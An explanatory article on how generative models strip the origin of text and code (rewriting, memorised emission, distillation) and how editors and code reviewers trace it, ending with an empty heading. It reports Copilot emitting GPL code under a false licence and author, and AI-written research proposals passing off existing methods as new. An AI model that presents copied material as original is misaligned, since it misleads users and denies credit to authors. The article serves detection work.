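# Laundering the Origin of Content Through Generative Models, and Tracing It

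## How a model separates content from its source

Content laundering means passing text, code, images or other material through a generative model in a way that hides its source, or the restrictions attached to it, from people who see the result. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are programs that produce new material after training on a large amount of existing material. An editor may receive a submission that follows another outlet's reporting point by point in different words, or a software maintainer may find a library they recognise under a different licence. Both need the material's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since.

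Language models lose the record of where content came from because of how they work. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token using probabilities computed from the text so far and from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The documents in the training material shape those numbers jointly, and no parameter records which document changed it. When a user gives the model a text to rewrite, the source is present in the input, but the output is still a new string of tokens with no source attached, unless the user asks for a citation or the product adds one.

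### The ties and what becomes of them

Wording is the most visible link between content and its source. Structure, such as the order of an argument, the plot of a story or the way a program divides its work among functions, is harder to see and tends to survive rewording. Credits, copyright notices, licences and file data (such as a date or camera model) accompany the content. International treaties protect many of these labels as rights management information, which *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) describes as information identifying a work, its author, its rights owner or its terms of use. Access records, such as download logs or a saved chat session, are separate from the content and show who had it and when.

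A model's output is a new file, so it lacks the source file's metadata. Credits and notices are also lost unless the model generates them, and those may be false. A thorough rewrite removes the original wording but often keeps some of the structure. The wording survives when a model repeats a training text. Access records are unaffected, but the user or the model's provider holds them, and an outsider may need a court order to read them.

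Licences depend more on people than on models, because whoever publishes a model chooses its label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application on the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link declared no licence. Among chains with a known licence at every link, permissive licences, which require little beyond credit, lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category of licence with heavier obligations lasted less than 7% of the time. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive label, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

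Part of that gap is probably coincidence. Developers label most of what they release as permissive, so labels downstream of a permissive dataset will usually match its licence even if nobody checked. The figures also cover only models whose publishers disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. They count labels and don't show whether a model legally inherits the licence of its training material, which is a separate dispute.

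### Rewriting, emission and distillation

Material can lose its source by three routes, and each leaves different evidence.

In *rewriting*, a user gives a model some material and asks for a new version of it. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, rebuilt a face-swapping program whose copyleft licence requires modified versions to carry the same terms. All 15 rewrites passed a fixed set of behavioural tests after the agents had repaired them, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. When the agents were told to redesign the program from the ground up, the median similarity to the original was 22%, measured with a tool that compares programs by their sequences of syntactic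 elements. The method has already been used outside research. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used an AI rewrite to move it off a copyleft licence.

In *emission*, the user makes a request without supplying any material, and the model outputs something it has memorised. A model has memorised a specific training text if it encodes the text in a way that lets someone recover it. Extraction means recovering that text, word for word or nearly so. In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, the software developer Drew DeVault (2022) showed the coding assistant Copilot reproducing a famous routine for fast inverse square roots, which is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. Copilot printed it with a weaker licence and the name of a man who had not written it. DeVault acknowledges that the prompt was deliberately provocative, but he thought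 an unlucky description of an ordinary task could have the same effect. Researchers have since extracted long passages of published books from models.

*Distillation* is the training of one model on the outputs of another. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a "teacher" model on the test questions of GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science exam. They then trained a small "student" model on a different set of medical questions, using both the correct answers and the teacher's scores for each possible answer. The student never saw the GPQA questions in training, yet it scored 74% on them, against 26% for the same kind of model without the contaminated teacher. When reading-comprehension questions replaced the medical ones, the student still reached 69%. It gained knowledge of answers through detailed numerical scores, which a commercial provider may not reveal. The experiment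 shows that influence can pass between models without the original text, though it does not show that anyone's prose passes the same way.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a longer chain, in which one model learns from copyrighted works, a successor learns from its filtered outputs, and so on through several generations. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that models trained naively on only their own outputs tend to degrade, but they argue that filtering and feedback can keep such a chain going. They also claim that tracing then becomes practically impossible, but this is a legal argument about where these methods lead, and they did not measure it.

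### Concealment, accident and legitimate reuse

Any of these routes can hide the origin of content without anyone intending it. A writer who asks for help with a paragraph whose origin she has forgotten may end up with the same text as a writer who deliberately disguises a stolen article. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that developers cannot reliably tell whether code from an assistant is new, based on open-source code or a partial copy of it. Mansurov and colleagues similarly argue that a researcher using distillation can inflate a benchmark score without meaning to if they don't know what the teacher model was trained on.

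A model's output is evidence that a source was lost, but rarely of a motive for removing it. Evidence of motive has to come from saved instructions, the timing of events or what people said at the time, and it can decide a case. Mezzi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a claim over the removal of rights management information fails unless the defendant knew or had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would assist or conceal an infringement.

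Much reuse is innocent because it involves no copying. A model's explanation of photosynthesis, for example, may draw on thousands of accounts and copy none of them. DeVault accepts that a human programmer may study free software and use what they learn in original work, but he denies that machine learning is similar, calling it "a glorified pattern recognition and reproduction engine". He concedes, however, that Copilot has some originality. His description is too sweeping to settle whether a particular output is copied, because the same model can produce original work on one request and copy on the next.

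People can also legitimately rewrite their own work, works whose copyright has expired and works they have permission to adapt. For software they don't have permission to adapt, there is an established procedure called a clean-room rewrite. One team studies a program and describes what it does, and people who have never seen the code write a new program from the description. A coding agent with the original among its files has no such separation. Even without the files, the model may have been trained on the code.

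### How "laundering" came into use

Critics applied the word "laundering" to Copilot almost at once. The TechnoLlama blog post *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* quotes a developer's tweet of 30 June 2021 that called the tool a form of "laundering open source code into commercial works". DeVault used the phrase "open source laundering" in June 2022.

That September the writer Andy Baio popularized the term "AI data laundering", but with a different meaning. He used it to describe technology companies that let academic and nonprofit groups collect data and train models in the name of research, then use the results commercially. In his account, the laundering happens before any user prompts a model. In 2024 Mansurov and colleagues used "data laundering" for raising benchmark scores through distillation, so two texts with the term in their titles may be about different practices.

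The legal variants are more recent. Mukherjee and Chang call the chain of models "copyright laundering." Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, applies "laundering" to AI rewrites that shed copyleft obligations. Jewitt and colleagues define "license laundering" as stripping or replacing rights and obligations along a supply chain, regardless of the publisher's intent. Unlike "money laundering," several of these uses do not presuppose a crime, so anyone who uses the word in a finding should state whether it alleges intent.

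### The legal minimum

Copyright is narrower than provenance. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, limits protection to the expression of an idea or fact. Anyone may use facts, procedures, systems and methods of operation. A rival may therefore report the facts in a news story but not copy its sentences, and may build a program that does the same job as another but not copy its code. Hatta concludes that AI rewrites of software often carry limited legal risk for this reason, but notes that similarity in non-literal elements can still support a claim.

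A copyright owner usually proves copying by showing access and substantial similarity. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, access means a reasonable opportunity to view, read, hear or copy the work before the disputed one existed. The court's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test* combines an objective comparison of specific expressive elements with the impression that the two works make on an ordinary audience. Proof of both access and substantial similarity creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant can rebut by showing independent creation. The claim fails if either is missing, except that under the court's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a similarity so striking that it rules out coincidence can replace proof of access.

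The three routes make different parts of this proof difficult. After a rewrite, access may be easy to show from the records, and the parties argue about similarity. With emission, the similarity is obvious, and they argue about whether the work was in the training material. Distillation makes both access and similarity harder to prove. An author would have to establish what the first model learned from and then, as Mukherjee and Chang stress, how her work persisted through each later round of training.

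An editor or a licence auditor may have reason to act even when a text does not infringe copyright. For example, a paraphrase that takes only facts and ideas can still breach a newsroom's rules on credit.

### What a test's error rates mean

Most tracing tests give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of laundered items that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of items that weren't laundered but are flagged anyway. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

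AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a test's performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen laundered item scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. A test with a respectable AUC can still be poor for making accusations, because AUC averages over thresholds that produce too many false positives for that use. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative for accusations.

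All of these figures depend on which innocent items were used for comparison. Moumoula and colleagues found that rewrites kept 54% of the outside software libraries that the original program used, 44 percentage points more than unrelated programs shared with it. But programs that do the same job tend to need the same libraries, so this overlap may not indicate origin. When the researchers compared the rewrites with programs written independently for the same tasks, one for each of six projects, the AUC fell to 0.45 for the libraries and was 0.40 for a wider set of distinctive details, neither distinguishable from chance.

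The base rate, the share of laundered items among everything tested, matters as much as the test. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submissions are laundered and that a test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 laundered items and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. In general, with base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F:

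share of flags that are right = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

If other evidence had already narrowed the items to a set in which half were laundered, about 95% of the same test's flags would be correct. A detector may therefore be quite useful for checking a short list of suspect items even if it is useless for screening a whole archive.

### The tracer's first decisions

The choice of test depends on the suspected route. If the source is known and a person had a copy of it, that suggests rewriting. If a model outputs recognisable passages that were not in the request, that suggests emission. If one model has another's knowledge or habits for no known reason, that suggests distillation. Routes can overlap, since public code may be both in an agent's workspace and in its model's training material.

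The methods a tracer can use depend on what they have access to. With only the output, they can compare it with a suspected source and look for deliberate marks, either a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can recognise) or signed metadata (a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file). With access to the model, they can also try extraction and membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. With the training data itself, they can attempt output attribution, which identifies the training documents that match or influenced a given output. For a suspected rewrite, however, the session log and file history may be more useful than any access to the model.

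| Access | Tests it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Comparison with a suspected source; search for matching passages; checks for a watermark or signed metadata | Needs a candidate source or a surviving mark; a missing mark proves nothing |
| Queries to the model | Extraction; membership inference from whatever the provider returns | Filters may block memorised text, and the provider may hide probabilities or change the model |
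| Model weights (the parameters themselves) | Exact probability of a chosen passage; fuller membership inference | Needs comparable texts that the model never trained on |
| Training data | Direct search for the work; output attribution | Presence in the data does not show that a given output came from it |

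## Tracing rewritten text to its source

An editor who suspects that an article is a rewrite usually has only the article to go on. The editor generally starts by looking for candidate sources, then pairs up matching passages, measures how much wording they share and compares their meaning. Finally, the editor looks for details that rewriting tends to preserve, such as a wrong date. These details often provide the best evidence.

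### Finding candidate sources

Names, sums of money and quotations make good search terms because a rewritten article has to keep them to be of much use. The editor should collect everything on the subject that appeared before the suspect text, including press releases, agency copy and official records, since two articles may be similar only because both writers used the same press release.

Sometimes a reader finds the source first. Harding's *Major Legacy Media Outlet Caught Red-Handed In AI Plagiarism Scandal* describes how a subscriber to *The New York Times* noticed that a book review was phrased much like an earlier review in *The Guardian*. The freelance reviewer admitted using AI, and the *Times* cut ties with him.

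Language models are better at recognising a source they are given than at finding one. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o turn each of 480 research papers on language processing into a disguised research proposal. When a language model was given both the proposal and the paper, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the paper through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any search, GPT-4o managed 33% and Claude 1%. Gupta and Pruthi attribute GPT-4o's lead to its having written the proposals.

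They also tried 36 of the proposals on Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism checker, and on OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and neither caught any. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the figures don't measure how often these systems would wrongly flag an original one. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may search better. Still, a clean report from a plagiarism checker is weak evidence that a text is original.

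### Measuring shared wording

After finding a candidate source, the editor aligns the two texts by pairing each passage of the suspect text with the candidate passage that makes the same point. The comparison is done by passage because a rewrite may merge or reorder sentences, and a single similarity score for two long articles can hide one copied section.

Suppose that a local paper prints this invented paragraph:

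> The Harwick town council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library. Councillor Dana Pryce said the roof needs £340,000 of repairs. The library opened in 1962.

The next day another site publishes this:

> Harwick's library on Mill Lane will shut after councillors backed closure by 7 votes to 4 on Tuesday. Repairing the roof would cost £340,000, according to councillor Dana Pryce. The building dates from 1962.

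A common way to measure overlap is to list every run of three consecutive words in each text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The original has 31 words and therefore 29 runs, and the later version has 34 words and 32 runs. Only three runs appear in both: "to 4 on", "4 on Tuesday" and "councillor Dana Pryce". There are two usual ways to turn that into a score:

containment = shared runs / runs in the suspect text = 3/32 ≈ 9%

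Jaccard similarity = shared runs / distinct runs in the two texts together = 3/(29 + 32 − 3) = 3/58 ≈ 5%

Containment is a better measure than Jaccard similarity when a short passage may come from a long source, because the source's length alone lowers Jaccard similarity.

Both scores are low, although the second paragraph repeats nearly every fact in the first. Changing one word in the middle of a passage breaks all three runs that contain it, so a few changed words can remove much of the overlap. The runs that still match are also poor evidence of copying, because anyone who reported on the meeting would have given the vote, the day and the councillor's name.

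Text-matching software has the same weakness because it searches for identical strings. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Göttingen, includes a study of paragraphs from research preprints, student theses and Wikipedia that two commercial paraphrasing tools had altered. Turnitin and PlagScan, a similar product, often missed the altered passages, particularly in the student theses, and missed more as the tools replaced more words.

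The same study also tested classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to distinguish paraphrased paragraphs from untouched ones. They did better when the rewriting was heavier. When one tool replaced about 19% of the words instead of 13%, the classifiers' average score rose by 5.6 points, apparently because the tool's substitutions form a pattern of their own. But the pattern differs from tool to tool. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, was 99.7% on the tool whose output it had trained on and 71.6% on the other. An editor can use such a classifier to learn that a passage has probably been through a paraphrasing tool, but not to find the original, because the classifier works without it.

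### Comparing meaning

Software can compare meaning by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and the network's training makes the lists similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more. Some researchers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

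Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) used this distance in *PADBen* to measure how far rewriting moves a text. Human-written texts and a model's paraphrases of them were only 0.068 apart, while freer restatements by the same model were 0.195 away. In another experiment, a smaller model paraphrased 100 human texts ten times in succession, and the distance from the originals rose from 0.085 to 0.134. A search by meaning can therefore often find a source after most of the shared wording is gone. Moderators use the same approach to look for rewritten propaganda.

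High embedding similarity is useful for finding candidate sources, but it is much weaker as evidence of copying. Two independent reports of the Harwick meeting would also have very similar embeddings, because they describe the same vote. The right baseline is the candidate's similarity to other articles on the same event whose writers are known to have worked independently. If the suspect text is no closer to the candidate than those articles are, the embedding score adds no evidence of copying.

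Embeddings can also miss small changes that alter meaning. Wahle points out that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all the words in place. Because paraphrase systems still sometimes match texts that differ in meaning, as Wahle also notes, a person has to read the aligned passages.

### What rewriting tends to keep

A model asked to reword an article has no information about the event beyond the article and what it learned in training. It can change the sentences, but it usually keeps the reporter's choices about what to include and the reporter's mistakes.

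The order of points is the easiest feature to check, but it is often the weakest evidence that two texts share a source. News writers put the most important fact first, so two reports of a vote will probably both open with the result. A shared digression is stronger evidence, for example if both articles stop at the same place to describe the history of the building. Choosing the same facts can also suggest a shared source, because a two-hour meeting yields far more facts than a short article can hold, and independent reporters rarely pick exactly the same ones.

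A quotation is stronger evidence of copying if only one reporter could have obtained it. A line from a private interview, unlike one from a public meeting, has to come from the interviewer or from someone who read the interview. Matching start and end points are also evidence, since two writers working from the same recording are unlikely to cut every quotation at the same words. References can reveal copying in academic writing. Two papers in one field will share many citations, but the same wrong page number in both suggests that one author never opened the cited work.

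Shared errors are often the strongest evidence of all, and a little arithmetic shows why. The effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of copying is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if copied) / P(evidence if independent)

Suppose the Harwick library opened in 1926 and the first reporter swapped two digits. Before noticing the date, the editor thinks there is a one in five chance of copying, or odds of 1 to 4. A copier might repeat the wrong date 80% of the time, and otherwise leave it out or correct it. An independent writer might arrive at the same wrong date 1% of the time. The error is 80 times as likely under copying, so the odds of copying rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The vote count hardly changes the odds, because both kinds of writer would almost certainly get it right.

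These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. If the council's own press release gave the wrong date, an independent writer might repeat it half the time. The ratio is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability of copying rises from 20% to just 29%. So the editor should look for a common source of the error before accusing anyone.

The calculation can also clear a writer. If the second article had not contained the wrong date, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2, and the odds would have dropped to roughly 1 to 20. Several shared errors strengthen a case, but the editor can multiply their ratios only if the errors arose separately, so three wrong figures from one faulty table count as one mistake. The editor also can't tell from a shared error who copied whom, and has to determine that from publication times and drafts.

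An error that only the suspect text contains can be just as revealing. London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local news sites, ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for older people. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American*, cites a Press Gazette report that the story appeared to come from *Greenwich Time*, a Connecticut newspaper, and was about an American town called Enfield. A site that collected stories by place name could easily make this mistake, but a reporter in London's Enfield probably wouldn't have.

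### Nota News

Nota is an AI company that sells writing and publishing tools to newsrooms. In September 2025 it launched Nota News, a network of 11 local news sites in English and Spanish, which it said would serve counties with little local reporting. It had taken all 11 sites offline by the end of March 2026.

The exposure began when Tom Lappas, publisher of the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, complained that several stories on Nota's Henrico site were "stolen" versions of *Citizen* articles and that the site had used staff photographs, according to Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026). A county spokesman had also noticed that some of the content seemed to come from the county or the *Citizen*. Poynter (2026) then compared the network's output with other local coverage and found more than 70 stories containing uncredited work by at least 53 journalists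 at 29 outlets, as well as more than 30 copied images. One of those journalists, a television reporter in Salt Lake City, had heard of the sites but learned only from Poynter that they had taken two of his stories.

Most of the rewriting was light. The stories largely kept the structure and information of the originals, and sometimes their errors. They reused quotations that the original reporters had obtained, usually after removing the mention of the outlet. One such mention remained in a Nota article about four high school students facing charges, which contained a sentence beginning "The Star is not naming the students involved" but mentioned *The Kansas City Star* nowhere else. The sentence describes another newspaper's editorial decision, so it is hard to explain its presence unless the text was copied.

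Another story, published in March 2026, reported as news that the Utah legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The legislature had passed it two years earlier, and the article drew on a television station's report from February 2024. Other mistakes in Nota's output are less useful for tracing. One article shortened the artist Georgia O'Keeffe's name to "Ga. O'Keeffe", which suggests automated editing but doesn't show where the text came from.

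Nota's account changed during the reporting. Chief executive Josh Brandau first told Axios that every story was "fact-checked and written by our editorial staff", but acknowledged that reporters had not followed a rule to rely only on primary sources. One of the network's two editors then told Poynter that he had put articles from local outlets through Nota's AI tools and published the results under his own name. He said that he could not meet his quota by ordinary reporting and that Nota had no written editorial rules. Brandau blamed contractors for not following the company's standards.

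Brandau also said the sites were experiments that the public was never meant to see. But Nota's press release at the launch had included the addresses of all 11. The company dismissed the editor on 30 March. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that Nota had closed the whole network by the following day. *The Boston Globe*, a Nota customer, stopped using the company's tools after the story came out, according to Kennedy's *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* (2026).

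The editor's admission makes this case unusually clear, but it covers only his own work. The other editor, whose byline was on 41 of the stories Poynter identified, declined to comment, so the finding about those stories is based on comparing the texts.

### What AI-text detectors can add

AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose predictable words. Others are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model produced the wording, not where the content came from. It would give the same result for a story generated from a video of a council meeting as for one generated from a rival's article. It would also miss a stolen article that a person rewrote by hand, and it might flag a writer's own draft that a model had polished.

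People are poor at recognizing text that a model has paraphrased. In an experiment in Wahle's thesis, 105 participants tried to identify scientific passages that GPT-3 had paraphrased, and they were right 53% of the time. The best automatic detector had an F1 score of 66%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its successors write more fluently.

Zha and colleagues built PADBen to test how well detectors cope with paraphrase. They started with 16,233 human texts, mostly single sentences, each paired with a paraphrase by a person. They added versions written by a model, model paraphrases of the human texts, and model-written texts that a model had paraphrased once or three times. They ran 11 detectors on five tasks. In one format, the detector got two sentences and had to decide which was which, and in the other it got a single sentence. The table shows the AUC scores (0.5 is chance) of RADAR, the strongest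 detector overall.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Two sentences side by side | One sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human text paraphrased by a person, or by a model | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Untouched human text, or model-written text | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Human text or model-written text, both paraphrased by a model | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Model-written text paraphrased once, or three times | 0.53 | 0.51 |
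| Untouched human text, or model-written text paraphrased three times | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can catch disguised model text but largely fail on disguised human text. The first half of that conclusion holds for RADAR, whose scores barely changed after three rounds of paraphrasing, but not for every detector. Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.79 to 0.61 in the side-by-side format. The seven general-purpose language models that the researchers used as detectors did worse still, scoring no higher than 0.69 on any task.

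The second half needs more care because the two results come from different comparisons. Disguised model text was compared with untouched human writing, while disguised human text was compared with text that had also been through a model, so the detector had to identify who wrote the text before its last rewrite. No task compared a model's paraphrase of human writing with untouched human writing, which is the comparison an editor most often needs. The closest is the table's first row, which compared a model's paraphrase with a person's. RADAR's 0.65 on single sentences is better than guessing, but far too weak to support an accusation.

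Detection at strict thresholds is worse than the AUC scores suggest. At a false positive rate of 5%, RADAR caught 31% of the single sentences that a model had written and then paraphrased three times. At 1%, it caught 6%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions are disguised model text. At the 5% setting, RADAR would flag 31 disguised texts and 45 human ones, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. At the 1% setting, it would flag about six disguised texts and nine human ones, so the ratio would be no better. Results in practice may be better, because whole articles give a detector more text to analyze than single sentences do, and Zha and colleagues used the detectors with their default settings. A newsroom should still know a detector's false positive rate on its own kind of writing before relying on it.

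A flag is a reasonable ground for asking a writer for notes, drafts and recordings, but it does not prove copying. The same is true of a watermark added by the model's provider. A watermark can show more reliably that a model wrote the text, but it does not identify the source either.

### Copied research ideas

Someone can copy another researcher's method without copying the wording, examples or data, and academic rules on credit still apply. Language models that propose research projects may do this without being asked, and Gupta and Pruthi set out to measure how often.

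Thirteen researchers in language processing were asked to examine 50 documents that models had written. Of these, 36 were new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 topics the researchers had named as their specialities. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do. Four came from a study in which experts had rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that generates whole papers.

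Gupta and Pruthi instructed the reviewers to presume plagiarism and search for it. The reviewers scored each document from 1, for a completely original idea, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the supposed sources' authors to ask whether they agreed.

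The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, and seven of those were point-by-point matches. The figure rises to 36% if it includes claims whose source authors nobody could reach. Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples. One was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", whose steps matched those of a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's confidence one by one. The proposal called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The experts in the earlier study had not noticed. They were judging novelty and feasibility, and nobody had told them to look for a source.

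Automatic checks helped little. The system that wrote the new proposals searches the literature for similar papers and discards any proposal that is too close to one, but this removes only about 1%. For the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, Turnitin never identified the source, and OpenScholar listed it among its suggestions once.

An obvious objection is that reviewers who are told to find plagiarism will report it too readily. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this, and their counts show that it happened. The source authors gave a verdict on 18 documents that reviewers had scored 4 or 5, and they lowered six to 3 or 2. If the unconfirmed claims are no more reliable, the 36% figure is too high. Source authors have already checked the claims behind the 24% figure, though they are not neutral judges of whether their own work was copied. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably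 higher, because the reviewers had limited time and may have missed sources.

The reviewers came from the researchers' own professional networks, and each chose three of five proposals to score, so the sample may not be typical. The model is also several generations old. More importantly, nobody reviewed human proposals under the same instructions. New methods in a busy field often combine two or three earlier ones, and some proposals by people would surely have scored a 4. The study shows that models sometimes present existing methods as new, but without that comparison it can't show whether they do so more often than researchers.

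## Judging whether code was copied through a model

Two programs that do the same job often look alike even when nobody copied anything. They have to accept the same inputs, follow the same file formats and return the same results. A code reviewer will therefore find more similarities that aren't due to copying than an editor comparing two articles. But most software projects, unlike most newsrooms, keep a dated record of every change.

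It helps to determine first whether the developer or the model had access to the original code, because that affects how much any resemblance means. The reviewer then compares the structure of the two programs, sets aside anything their function or a standard requires, and looks in what remains for mistakes carried over from the original. Finally, the reviewer checks the developer's account against the development record.

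### Who and what had access to the original

A clean-room rewrite controls access to the original code. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, Willison (2026) gives the example of Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. If the people who wrote Compaq's version never saw IBM's code, any resemblance must come from the specification they worked from, the demands of the task or chance.

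Separation can protect a project even if it began with copying. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1992, a programmer brought his former employer's code to Altai and used it for about 30% of a new program. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away, kept him out of the project and had eight other programmers rewrite the affected parts. The court held that the new version did not infringe, although Altai still had to pay damages for the old one.

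Coding agents make this kind of separation harder. The developer may know the original well and pass on its design in the instructions without pasting any code. The agent may also open the original while it works. Starting in an empty folder doesn't rule this out, because an installed Python library usually includes its source code, and an agent with web access can download the rest. A reviewer needs to know which files and pages the developer gave the agent and which others it could reach.

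The model may also have learned the original in training. In *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Theodore Tso (2026) considers having one model write a specification from the code and a second model write a new program from the specification. He argues that the result may still be too similar if the second model was trained on the original, whatever the process is called. He points to an experiment that recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from a Claude model. Altai could keep one programmer out of its rewrite, but a developer can't exclude part of a model's training in the same way. Copying by this route is emission, which the programmers suing in *Doe v. GitHub* also allege.

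Access to the original code makes copying possible but doesn't prove it. A maintainer who has read a program for ten years can still write a different one, so the reviewer also has to compare the two programs.

### How a similarity tool compares code

JPlag, a free tool from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, looks for copying among student programs. It reads each program as a compiler would and turns it into a sequence of tokens. These tokens are labels for structural elements, such as "loop start" or "assignment", not the pieces of words that a language model produces. JPlag discards comments, layout and variable names, and generally the values of numbers and strings, so it ignores most of what a student would change first to disguise copying.

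This small Python function adds up the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            result = result + p
    return result
```

In simplified form, the function's tokens are function start, assignment, loop start, condition start, assignment, condition end, loop end, return, and function end. Renaming every variable leaves all nine unchanged, so JPlag would still find a complete match.

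The tool then searches two token sequences for the longest run that appears in both, marks that run as matched and repeats the search on what is left. It stops when no shared run reaches a minimum length, which prevents trivial matches from counting. Because the runs can be anywhere, moving a function to another part of the file hides little. JPlag reports the result in two ways:

average similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

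maximum similarity = matched tokens / tokens in the shorter program

If a program of 2,000 tokens and one of 8,000 share 500 matching tokens, their average similarity is 1,000/10,000 = 10% and their maximum similarity is 500/2,000 = 25%. The maximum is the better measure when someone may have copied a small program into a large one.

### What a low score leaves open

The function above could also be written like this:

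```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p > 0)
```

The second version's simplified tokens are function start, return, call and function end. The longest run it shares with the first version is a single token, so the similarity is zero. The two functions still do the same thing, and a programmer or a model could easily have written the second while looking at the first.

Corbet (2026) makes the same point in *The relicensing of chardet* by imagining a model that translates a Python library into Lisp, a language with a very different form. A similarity checker would find little in common between the two versions, but most people would say that the new code derived from the old. Scores can fall a long way even without a change of language, as they did for the redesigned versions of the face-swapping program, which had a median similarity of 22%.

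A program can also score low even if its data was copied. Some programs depend on large tables of numbers that took more work to produce than the code around them. A tool that discards values can't distinguish a copied table from a new one, so the reviewer has to compare the tables directly.

A low score is strong evidence against a lightly edited copy, because light editing leaves most token runs intact, but it is much weaker evidence against a thorough rewrite. Suppose that nearly all independently written programs would score below 2%, and that half of all thorough rewrites would too. A score below 2% would then only about halve the odds of a thorough rewrite.

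A high score can also mislead, because the matched code may be standard setup code or the output of a generator that both developers used. A reviewer can use the percentage to decide where to look, but has to read the matched passages to see whether there is anything to explain. In a program of 10,000 tokens, 1% is 100 tokens, which might be scattered boilerplate or one copied function.

### Setting aside what function and standards dictate

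File formats are the clearest case of programs having to resemble each other. Adobe publishes a specification of Photoshop's PSD format so that other developers can write programs that read and save it. Every PSD file begins with the characters "8BPS", and any program that opens the format has to recognise them. The specification also fixes the order of the fields in the file, so finding the same characters or field order in two image editors is not evidence of copying.

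Interfaces between programs have a similar effect. To replace an old library without breaking the software that uses it, a new library has to keep the names of the public functions and accept the same inputs. In *Altai*, the court set aside elements dictated by efficiency or by outside requirements such as compatibility, along with material in the public domain, and then compared what was left of the programs.

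JPlag can exclude common code, such as a template that both projects started from, if the reviewer supplies that code. For other similarities, the best guide is a control, which is a program with the same function written by someone who had no contact with the original. A feature that also appears in the control is poor evidence of copying. In the face-swapping experiment, shared software libraries were poor evidence because the control used them too.

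### Inherited bugs and odd choices

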